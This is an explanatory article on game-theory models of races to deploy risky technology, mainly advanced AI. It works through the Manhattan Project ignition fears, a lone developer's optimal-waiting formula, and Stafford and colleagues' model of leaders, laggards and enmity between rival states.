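# When rivals should delay a risky technology and wait for safety research

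## What is the choice between cutting corners and waiting?

When rivals compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology, each must decide whether to build and use a version of it now, which is called deploying, or wait. Waiting gives researchers time to learn how to lower the risk of a disaster, but it also gives a rival time to win. A player cuts corners if it deploys without waiting for available research to make the technology safer. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, have modelled this choice mostly with artificial intelligence in mind. The clearest example is the earlier Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

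In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Compton also feared that Germany would build the bomb first, which was a reason to hurry. In a June 1942 memo he warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due.

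The physicists became less afraid of ignition as they learned more. Hans Bethe, who would lead the theoretical work at Los Alamos, first calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski and Teller later did a fuller calculation, and argued in a 1946 report that heated air would always lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

Accounts differ on how sure the physicists were, before the first test on July 16, 1945, that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) open *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper on technology races between states, with this episode and write that the physicists stayed worried right up to the test. But in a 1991 interview with the science journalist Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea nonsense and said that the matter was "absolutely clear" beforehand.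 Enrico Fermi took bets on the night of the test on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but as a joke to ease the tension.

Bethe was there, though he was speaking 46 years later, and his certainty rested on theory. At the time, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that even the 1946 report recommended more work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The measurements came from an accelerator at Oak Ridge in the 1950s, and according to Wiescher and Langanke, they showed fusion to be even less likely than the report had assumed. So the theorists who had done the calculations were probably confident, but they did not yet have the data that would prove them right.

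By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme like the American one. The Allies continued to fear a German bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of an intelligence mission into occupied Europe, did not conclude until November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans tested their bomb. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains why the Americans started their project and hurried, but it can't explain the date of the test.

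*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes how General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, ordered the test for the 16th so that President Truman would know whether he had the weapon when he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. A storm arrived that night, and rain would have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding area. The leaders moved the detonation from 4:00 to 5:30 in the morning, even though the later time meant more witnesses to a secret operation. They were willing to wait an hour and a half for safety, but not so long that Truman would begin the talks without an answer.

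### Four ingredients

The general problem has four parts: a prize for being first; a shared disaster, meaning one that would harm everyone, including whoever caused it; a risk of that disaster that falls as knowledge grows; and a rival who may act sooner.

The difficulty mostly disappears if any one of these four conditions is missing. Without a prize, nobody would have a reason to hurry. If the disaster struck only the player who caused it, a cautious player could let a reckless rival take the consequences. If the risk stayed the same however much anyone learned, waiting would bring no safety. And a developer with no rival could take as long as it thought worthwhile. The Manhattan Project met all four conditions in 1942, at least as its leaders saw things. By July 1945 Germany was no longer a rival, and the pressure to hurry came from a conference date instead.

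Stafford and colleagues find the same parts in the competition between the United States, China and other powers over military and intelligence uses of AI. They rely on the analysts Geist and Lohn for the third part, the risk that falls with knowledge. Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that the most dangerous time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. They expected the danger to shrink with time and technical progress. A state under pressure from a rival may deploy the capability during that early period.

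### The terms, in one small example

Suppose two restaurants share an old wooden building, and each owner wants to have the first wood-fired oven on the street. Whoever installs one first will keep the street's customers, and the other will drop the plan, so only one oven will ever be lit. Fitters are still learning how to install these ovens in wooden buildings. An oven installed today has a one in five chance of burning the building down, but in a month fitters will be able to install one with no risk. A fire would cost each owner £100,000. All the figures are invented.

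An **externality** is a cost that one person's action imposes on someone else. An owner who opens today exposes herself and her neighbour to an expected loss of £20,000 each (a fifth of £100,000), but she considers only her own loss when deciding. States also impose externalities, on a larger scale. Stafford and colleagues mention cyberweapons that the US government developed and that criminals then stole and used, endangering people around the world.

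**Enmity**, written *e*, is how bad a rival's victory is for a player, as a fraction of how bad the shared disaster is. If the disaster would cost an owner £100,000 and coming second would cost her £20,000, her enmity is 0.2. If coming second would cost her £80,000, it is 0.8. Two sisters who pool their takings would have an enmity of 0. Enmity measures what a player stands to lose, whatever the reason, so it can be high without any hatred. Stafford and colleagues think Britain is unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

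Compton's reported views give a real but shaky example of where someone fell on the enmity scale. In 1959 the writer and Nobel laureate Pearl Buck reported him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Somebody who believes that has an enmity below 1, even towards the Nazis. He also reportedly told Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million.) Kent finds it hard to see how any calculation could have produced such a number, and Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up on the spot. It is still a rare case of an official naming the risk at which he would have held back.

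The **leader** is the rival with more technical knowledge, and the **laggard** is the one with less. If one owner's fitter has already practised on two ovens and the other owner's fitter has only read the manual, the first owner leads. She may not lead for long, since a good week's training could put the other fitter ahead.

A **hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that whenever the neighbour is still closed on a Monday morning, she has a one in ten chance of opening by Sunday. The hazard rate is then 10 per cent a week, and the chance that she is still closed after ten weeks is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

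A **discount rate** measures impatience. An owner who values £105 next year the same as £100 today has a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. The higher her rate, the more she loses from a month's delay, whether or not she has a neighbour to worry about.

The remaining terms describe what happens when both owners choose at the same time. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives one owner's expected loss, in thousands of pounds, at the two levels of enmity.

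| She | Her neighbour | Loss if *e* = 0.2 | Loss if *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | 10 | 40 |
| opens now | waits | 20 | 20 |
| waits | opens now | 36 | 84 |
| opens now | opens now | 28 | 52 |

The 36, for instance, is 20 for the risk of fire plus 16 for the four in five chance that the neighbour's oven works and the neighbour wins the street's customers.

An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. It need not be a good outcome. With enmity at 0.8, the owner expects to lose less by opening now, whether her neighbour waits (20 instead of 40) or opens (52 instead of 84). The same is true for the neighbour, so both open and each expects to lose 52. If both had waited, each would have expected to lose only 40. A situation like this, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off, is called a **prisoner's dilemma**.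 A promise to wait does not solve it, because each owner gains by breaking the promise.

If enmity is 0.2 and the building, ovens and fire risk stay the same, the owners face a **coordination game**. Each owner prefers to wait if her neighbour waits (10 against 20) and to open if her neighbour opens (28 against 36). Both waiting and both opening are now equilibria, and an owner who trusts her neighbour to wait has no reason to cheat.

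The change comes at *e* = 0.4. An owner who waits while her neighbour also waits loses an average of 50*e*, because she comes second half the time and loses *e* × 100 when she does. If she opens alone, she loses 20 whatever *e* is. The two losses are equal when 50*e* = 20. Below that level the owners need only confidence in each other, but above it they need something that changes what each of them gains by going first.

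### How much care, and when to act

"Skimping on safety" covers two choices that people often treat as one. The first is how much care to take in a decision that a player is making anyway. The owner who opens today can pay for fire doors, or give the fitter three days instead of one. She knows what these precautions do and has to decide whether they are worth the money and the lost time. The second choice is when to act while knowledge is still growing. The fitters will work out a new method next month, and she can't buy it today at any price.

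The Trinity test involved both care and timing. Carr records that the Army stationed 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles at the site in case fallout forced an evacuation. This was a matter of care, because the Army knew how to move people out of danger and only had to provide the soldiers and vehicles. More vehicles would not have reduced the uncertainty left by the missing measurements of nitrogen fusion. That was a matter of timing, since removing the uncertainty meant delaying the test until somebody had built the accelerator and run the experiments.

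The two choices also differ in how often they are made. In the simplest case, a player chooses a level of care once, from a known set of precautions. A player that waits must decide again each day, with a little more knowledge and perhaps news of the rival, which may deploy on any of those days. Deciding how much care to take therefore doesn't settle whether to delay, because a developer can carefully apply every existing precaution and still deploy too soon.

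Early models of AI races dealt with how much care each team takes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams that each choose a level of safety once, with less safety bringing a team closer to winning. The oven example borrows their scale of enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. Stafford and colleagues then studied waiting. In their model, two states decide in every period whether to deploy or hold back while their knowledge grows by chance. A state that deploys can still take care by choosing a less capable version that it understands better. Stafford and colleagues say that no earlier study of races had combined shared risk, growing knowledge and the option to wait in one model.

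## How long would a developer wait alone, and how much does a rival shorten the wait?

A developer with no rival would still deploy eventually, because it gains nothing from a technology it never uses. How long it waits depends on how quickly research lowers the risk, how impatient it is, and how bad a disaster would be compared with a success. A short formula combines these three factors, and including a rival requires only two more quantities.

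### The lone developer's rule

Suppose a company can deploy a new technology once, whenever it likes. Success would be worth V to the company, and a disaster would cost it H. The risk of disaster starts at p0 and falls over time as p(t) = p0 · exp(−kt), where t is the time in years and k is the rate at which research lowers the risk. The company discounts future payoffs at rate r.

If the company deploys when the risk is p, it can expect

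(1 − p)V − pH = V − p(V + H).

The company gains V + H whenever research turns a disaster into a success, because that sum is the difference in value between the two outcomes.

Now suppose the company considers waiting a little longer. Research lowers the risk at a rate of kp a year, so waiting gains the company kp(V + H) a year. But everything it expects from the technology also arrives later, which costs it r times that expected value. At first there is plenty of risk to remove and the gain is larger. As the risk shrinks, so does the gain, and the company should deploy when the two are equal:

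kp(V + H) = r(V − p(V + H)).

Solving for p gives the risk at which the company should stop waiting:

p* = rV / ((r + k)(V + H)).

The formula for p* is the product of two fractions. The first, V/(V + H), is the break-even risk, at which deploying is as good as never deploying. The second, r/(r + k), compares impatience, measured by the discount rate r, with the speed of research, k. The second fraction is always less than 1, so a company that can wait should never deploy at the break-even risk. If research is fast compared with the discount rate, the company should wait until the risk is far below break-even. If the risk starts below p*, the company should deploy at once.

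Suppose success is worth £1 billion, a disaster would cost £9 billion, and the risk starts at 10 per cent. The discount rate is 5 per cent a year (r = 0.05), and k is 0.5, so the risk falls by about 39 per cent a year. The break-even risk is one in ten, so deploying today would gain the company nothing on average. The second fraction is 0.05/0.55, or one eleventh, which makes p* about 0.9 per cent. The risk takes about 4.8 years to fall that far. Deploying then is worth £909 million on average, or about £715 million in today's terms.

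This assumes the company counts the whole £9 billion. If it would lose only £1 billion itself and other people would bear the rest, it would accept a risk of 4.5 per cent and wait only 1.6 years. So a developer can skimp on safety even when it has no rival.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose a rival may deploy first, at a hazard rate of m a year. If it does, the company loses its chance and is left with an expected value of Q. Q covers everything that follows from the rival's deployment: lost customers, any benefits that reach the company anyway, and the chance that the rival's version causes the shared disaster.

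Waiting now has a second cost. Besides receiving its reward later, the company may drop from the value of its own deployment to Q, and this happens at rate m. The two sides balance when

kp(V + H) = r(V − p(V + H)) + m(V − p(V + H) − Q),

and the accepted risk becomes

p* = ((r + m)V − mQ) / ((k + r + m)(V + H)).

With the earlier numbers and m set to 0.5, the rival has a 39 per cent chance of deploying within a year. The table shows how the company's choice depends on what it would be left with.

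| Company's position if the rival deploys first | Accepted risk | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.9% | 4.8 years |
| Gains £909 million (Q = 0.91V) | 0.9% | 4.8 years |
| Gains nothing (Q = 0) | 5.2% | 1.3 years |
| Loses £500 million (Q = −0.5V) | 7.6% | about half a year |
| Loses £1 billion (Q = −V) | 10% | none |

In the second row, the rival is just as likely to deploy first as in the rows below, but the company waits as long as it would alone. The rival's success is worth £909 million to the company, the same as its own deployment would be worth at the best moment, so it loses nothing if the rival goes first. If the rival's success were worth more to it, say the full £1 billion with no risk, the company would wait about 6.1 years and hope that the rival moved first. A rival therefore puts pressure on the company to hurry only if the company would lose something by coming second.

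That loss can be small. Leaving aside the risk that the rival's version causes a disaster, a loss of £1 billion is enough to make the company deploy immediately at a risk of one in ten. That loss is an enmity of only 0.11, since the disaster would cost £9 billion. Even without enmity, a rival that deploys at a risk of 5.6 per cent exposes the company to an expected loss of £500 million from a disaster. A careful developer therefore has a reason to hurry if it expects its rival to be careless and if deploying first would stop the rival from deploying.

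If the company faced a rival and still tried to wait the full 4.8 years, the rival would have a 91 per cent chance of deploying first.

The formula treats m as fixed, as though the rival ignored the company. A real rival would make the same calculation, and each side's haste would give the other more reason to hurry. Stafford and colleagues model both sides' choices. The formula also assumes that risk falls on a known schedule even while nobody uses the technology, but some dangers may become apparent only in use.

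### Option value and preemption

Economists studied both the value of waiting and the effect of rivals long before they applied these ideas to AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible. They showed that if people will later learn more about the costs and benefits, they should be more reluctant to develop now, even if they don't mind risk. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called **option value**. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the same idea to business. It argues that a firm that can wait should not start a barely profitable project, because starting it gives up the chance to learn more first. The lone developer who would break even at a risk of 10 per cent but waits for 0.9 per cent is in a similar position.

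Strictly speaking, waiting has option value only if the developer might learn something unexpected. Under the waiting rule, the developer knows in advance how the risk will fall, so it could choose its deployment date on the first day. If test results could turn out better or worse than expected, it should instead decide which results would lead it to deploy.

**Preemption** means acting early to stop a rival from acting first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied two firms that could adopt a technology whose cost fell with time. Each wanted to adopt later, when it was cheaper, but also just before the other. The fear of being second can make the first adoption earlier, until going first is no better than going second and the first firm has lost everything it could have gained by waiting.

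But competition can also lengthen the wait. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2002) combined option value with preemption and found two possible outcomes. In one, a firm invests early to get ahead. In the other, both firms wait longer than a single firm would, because each knows that investing would start a race. The waiting rule can't produce this longer delay, because the rival in it never reacts.

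*Researcher's Dilemma* (2017), by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, comes close to the rule in a different setting. A scientist can let an idea mature into a better paper, but waiting risks being scooped by another scientist who may be working on the same idea in secret. Waiting improves the scientist's paper, whereas it lowers the company's risk of a disaster. The two cases also differ in who bears the damage, since a hasty paper mostly hurts its author's reputation and a hasty deployment may harm the rival too.

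Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms working on a technology that is dangerous to develop. Each firm decides when to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that keeps wrongly assuming its rival is about to stop. In several versions of the model, these two limits are close together, so competition takes the technology little further than a monopolist would.

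Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI laboratories. They pass through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, while a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 0.083. A laboratory with a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month should accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. Because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds, the reduction it requires triples to 0.0075, which is still far below 0.083. In the model, the contest for a commercial prize accounts for the remaining gap.

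The size of that contest effect is more an assumption than a finding. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories in the model would choose that speed. If real laboratories are moving fast for other reasons, such as doubting that the danger exists, Gan would be wrongly attributing the effect of those reasons to competition.

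### How long should a society wait?

A society can use the lone developer's rule if it counts everyone's gains and losses and has no rival. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how long to wait in the case of advanced AI, and they disagree mostly about what to include in V and H.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) weighs gains in consumption against the risk of extinction. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent they gain, so they should use the AI. As they grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI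 when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

When they reach that point depends on how much people who already have plenty benefit from extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then rise about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling, they should stop after 4.5 years in one version and 2.4 in another. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not use the AI at all, because the cost is then 12 per cent of consumption. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

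He answers how long to run a dangerous technology, which is easy to mistake for how long to wait before starting it. Each year of use carries the same risk whenever it happens, so delaying the start would not reduce the risk. He would be less cautious if AI lengthened people's lives, because its benefits would then be of the same kind as its dangers and could justify much larger risks.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from that exception. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Bostrom counts the remaining years of life of everyone now alive and gives no weight to people who might be born later. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, it would cure ageing and give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everybody would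 die at once.

Delay is harmful on this view because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a successful launch would have saved most of them if it had come in time. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent.

When the risk can fall over time, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is the same as the lone developer's rule, with the yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent in place of the discount rate. V is the 1,360 years a person gains from success, and H is the 40 years lost in a disaster. In the first two columns below, the accepted risk follows from the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

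| Risk falls each year by | Accepted risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A developer waits longest when safety research is slow but still useful. If the research is very fast, it is soon finished, and if it hardly helps, people die during the delay for little gain in safety.

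A 19 per cent chance of killing everyone is far higher than the 0.9 per cent risk that the imaginary company accepted. Slower research explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from H, the harm of a disaster relative to the benefit of success. H was 9 for the company. It is only about 0.03 for Bostrom's average person, who would lose 40 years of life in a disaster and gain 1,360 from success.

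Impatience shortens the wait in the company's case, but when Bostrom discounts future years of life at 3 per cent, the wait usually gets longer. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, it grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. Most of the potential gain lies centuries away, so discounting reduces the 1,360 years to be gained to the equivalent of about 14, but the 40 years at risk only to about 18. If life after success would also be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait instead.

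Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to change. He expects a burst of progress once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, exists and researchers can study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the eight scenarios he tries, if the risk starts at 50 per cent, the recommended pause lasts between 3.6 months and 4.1 years, and most often 1.3 years. These figures depend on his guesses about the size of the burst, which nobody has measured yet.

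He models option value by adding safety tests with uncertain results. The tests lengthen the average wait in four scenarios and shorten it in the other four. In the third scenario, for instance, the wait rises from 1.3 years to 3.2, and in the second it falls from 6.3 years to 4.2. Tests are worth having in every scenario, because people can launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones.

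Many people would reject the starting assumption that only those now alive count. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that existing people also care whether their children live happily and whether the world ends. Bostrom treats the focus on people now alive as one part of a fuller ethics. He also notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely.

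Counting future generations makes H much larger, if those people would have lived even without the new technology. In the company's example, raising H from 9 times V to 999 times V lowers the accepted risk to about one in 11,000 and lengthens the wait from 4.8 years to 14. The wait grows slowly because the risk keeps falling by 39 per cent a year. If research slowed down as it got harder, caring about future people could mean waiting for generations. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The developer's owners may be such people.

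Waiting can also be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025; later version January 2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which standing still is perfectly safe. If a risky technology such as nuclear weapons already exists, faster progress can bring protection sooner and make people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. They recognise that new experiments can be dangerous, but explain that doing the same experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged. Speed does add risk if crowding experiments together makes them disproportionately dangerous (passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

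Their paper gives a reason to keep progress going but does not set a date for deploying any particular technology. The waiting rule treats an existing danger like a rival, except that the loss if it comes first is the disaster itself. Suppose old technologies carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of the same £9 billion disaster, and deploying the new one would end that danger. The lone developer should then accept a risk of 2.7 per cent and wait 2.6 years instead of 4.8. Old dangers give much less reason to hurry if the new technology would leave them in place.

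All these answers assume that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom considers a single developer that reaches AGI first, which could use some of its lead for extra precautions without a treaty or a regulator. The pause would last only until a competitor caught up, and in 2026 he judged that the leading developer was a few months ahead. If the lead were three months and the best pause 1.3 years, the leader could complete less than a fifth of the pause before losing its lead, and its rivals would have to wait too for the rest.

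## When do two rivals both wait, and when does one deploy early?

The waiting rule treated the rival's haste as fixed. A November 2022 working paper by Stafford and colleagues, labelled "preliminary", instead models two states that respond to each other. In July 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, still listed the paper without naming a journal, so referees may never have checked its proofs.

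### How the race works

The two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, which goes to the first to deploy the technology successfully. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. The race runs in periods, each with the same steps.

1. Each state sees both knowledge levels.
2. Without knowing the other's choice, each state waits or deploys. A state at level 2 can deploy its full version, the most capable it can build, or a reduced version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only one version, which counts as its full version.
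3. The more capable version gets the first attempt, and a coin toss decides between equals. The attempt wins the race, causes the shared disaster or fails harmlessly. If it fails, the other state makes its own attempt, provided it chose to deploy.
4. If the race is still open, each state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level.

An attempt to use a weapon might fail harmlessly because the weapon has a design flaw or the target has a good defence. The full version of a weapon carries a higher risk of disaster than the reduced version, since the state has had less time to test it. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice during the Cold War, when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him first. His forces could then respond even if communications broke down, but he knew a foolish act by a subordinate might start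 a nuclear war.

A state at level 2 that deploys its reduced version is exactly as capable as a state at level 1 that deploys the only version it has, but the level 2 state runs a lower risk of disaster because it knows more about the technology. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology, so its attempts always succeed and never cause a disaster. The first state to reach level 3 therefore wins, and if both reach it at the same time, each has an even chance of winning.

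A state gets 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, whoever caused it, where *e* is enmity and lies between 0 and 1. The states do not discount future payoffs, so delay alone does not lower their payoffs. The only danger in waiting is that the rival may win.

### When tied rivals both wait

Suppose both states are at level 2 and plan to wait until one of them reaches level 3. They learn at the same rate, so each has an even chance of winning, and neither causes a disaster. Waiting is therefore worth −*e*/2 to each.

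Now suppose one of them tries the reduced version once. Let *q* be the chance that the attempt ends the race, whether in victory or in disaster, and let *d* be the chance that it causes a disaster. If the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, both states go back to waiting. The attempt is worth

−*d* − (1 − *q*)*e*/2.

This is better than −*e*/2 if *qe*/2 is greater than *d*. Both states will therefore wait only if

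*e* · *q* ≤ 2*d*.

A state that deploys has probability *q* of escaping its even chance of losing, but it accepts a risk *d* of disaster. The same formula gives the restaurant owners' limit of 0.4, with *q* = 1 and *d* = 0.2. The full version has to pass the same test with its own, higher values of *q* and *d*.

The speed of research does not affect whether both states wait. Slower research lengthens the wait, but these states do not mind the delay, and both are equally likely to win at the end of it.

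In this example, a reduced version ends the race half the time (*q* = 0.5) and causes a disaster one time in twenty (*d* = 0.05). Research is so slow that the states can ignore it, and a state that deploys keeps trying until the race ends. One in ten of the attempts that end the race is a disaster, so the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if either state deploys. The table gives one state's payoff at three levels of enmity.

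| This state | Its rival | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| deploys | waits | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| waits | deploys | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| deploys | deploys | −0.235 | −0.19 | −0.145 |

The −0.37, for instance, is 0.10 for the risk of disaster plus 0.27 for the nine in ten chance that the rival wins.

With enmity at 0.3, each state does better by deploying, whether its rival waits (−0.10 against −0.15) or deploys (−0.235 against −0.37). Both therefore deploy and get −0.235 each, although both would have preferred the −0.15 they would each have had if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it leaves the two states with a one in ten chance of disaster.

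The dilemma disappears at an enmity level of 0.2. A state that deploys alone then gets −0.10, the same as it would get by waiting, and at any lower level it would do worse by deploying. Trust is then enough for both states to wait, as it is for the restaurant owners at low enmity.

But they do need that trust, because in every column a state whose rival is going to deploy does better by deploying too. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent either way, and deploying gives the state an even chance of winning. Tan (2025) builds on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a disaster would do both players the same harm whoever caused it, and the rival is going to deploy anyway, then the size of that harm does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting. Tan concludes that a worse disaster does not deter anyone and only enlarges what he calls the "suicide region",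 the range of cases in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

The argument is right about a state whose rival will deploy regardless. If the rival is willing to wait, the state is choosing between a 10 per cent risk and none, so the harm from a disaster counts in full. That harm also counts if research is fast enough to matter. For example, if each state has a one in four chance of moving up a level every period, a second state that deploys makes it more likely that the race will end in a risky attempt before anyone has mastered the technology. With the same *q* and *d*, both states deploying the reduced version stops being an equilibrium once enmity falls below about 0.055. That is very low, so most rivals are still in danger of rushing because the other side does.

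Other models also turn from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game as the risk rises. Tan reports that RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), found that restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while in his own model the rival is already accelerating. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar switch in a model of two firms. If the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too.

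*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, calls the second situation by its older name, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but a hunter who expects to be deserted should settle for a rabbit. The essay suggests that building nuclear weapons may be a prisoner's dilemma, while using them is a stag hunt if each side could survive an attack and strike back.

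### Why a laggard might gamble

Suppose the states are not tied, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can expect less from waiting, because it has two levels to climb and the leader has only one. But its only version is also riskier than the reduced version available to the leader. The laggard holds back if it does not much mind losing or if its version rarely works, and deploys if it is hostile and fairly capable.

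Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to take a forbidden shortcut if they might be caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating.

Their second proposition is that the chance of disaster over the whole race depends on *e* · *q*, where *q* is the chance that a level 1 version, or the equally capable reduced version, ends the race in one attempt.

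- If *e* · *q* is at most 2*d*, nobody deploys before level 3 and the risk is zero.
- If *e* · *q* is above 2*d* but below a second threshold, the laggard waits unless it catches up. The race is then riskier when the states are tied.
- If *e* · *q* is above the second threshold, the laggard deploys at once. The race is then riskier when the states are unequal.

The proposition holds when the reduced version is safe enough, the full version is moderately risky, and research is either slow enough or fast enough. Stafford and colleagues report that the pattern also appears in numerical calculations under many other conditions, as long as the full version is not far riskier than the reduced one and the best version at level 2 works often enough.

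In their example of the three regions, the full version has an 11 per cent risk of disaster per attempt and the reduced version has a 1 per cent risk. At level 2, the full version ends the race a quarter of the time, and each state has a 1 per cent chance per period of moving up a level. With these values, the model's restrictions limit *q* to between 11 and 15 per cent. Solving the model with *q* at 13 per cent gives the risks below.

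| Enmity | Laggard | Leader | Risk of disaster, unequal race | Risk of disaster, tied race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.16 | waits | waits | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | waits | deploys reduced version | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.90 | deploys | deploys reduced version | 44% | 7.2% |

The laggard starts to gamble when enmity passes about 0.86. At an enmity of 0.50, the unequal race is safer than the tied race, but the difference is too small to show after rounding. At 0.90, the unequal race is about six times as dangerous. In this example, the harm from a laggard that gambles is far greater than the safety gained when a laggard gives up.

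The size of the jump depends heavily on the settings. Each attempt by the laggard has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and only a 2 per cent chance of winning. It still tries because the leader is already trying its reduced version and will almost certainly win if the laggard does not. Losing lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.9, so a disaster is only slightly worse for it than losing.

The finding that laggards sometimes give up is older than the finding that they sometimes gamble. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that economists studied discouraged laggards in the 1980s, using models of research races with no shared disaster. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) points out that actors who learn they are far behind may concede the prize, which lowers the risk. On gambling, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised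 AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' positions in a race affected how safely they behaved.

### Why the leader may deploy first

One reason for the leader to deploy early is that the laggard might catch up. If the leader expects that both states would deploy once they were level, it would rather try to win before then. In the example, this reason alone is enough to make the leader deploy early when enmity is 0.50. When enmity is 0.16, the leader expects to lose less in a tied race, so it can wait.

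The leader's other reason to deploy is that, when the laggard is already deploying, winning first can prevent a disaster. At 0.90, the chance of disaster would be about 75 per cent if the leader waited while the laggard gambled. The leader lowers it to 44 per cent by deploying its reduced version. Stafford and colleagues liken this to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it fears what its rival will do later.

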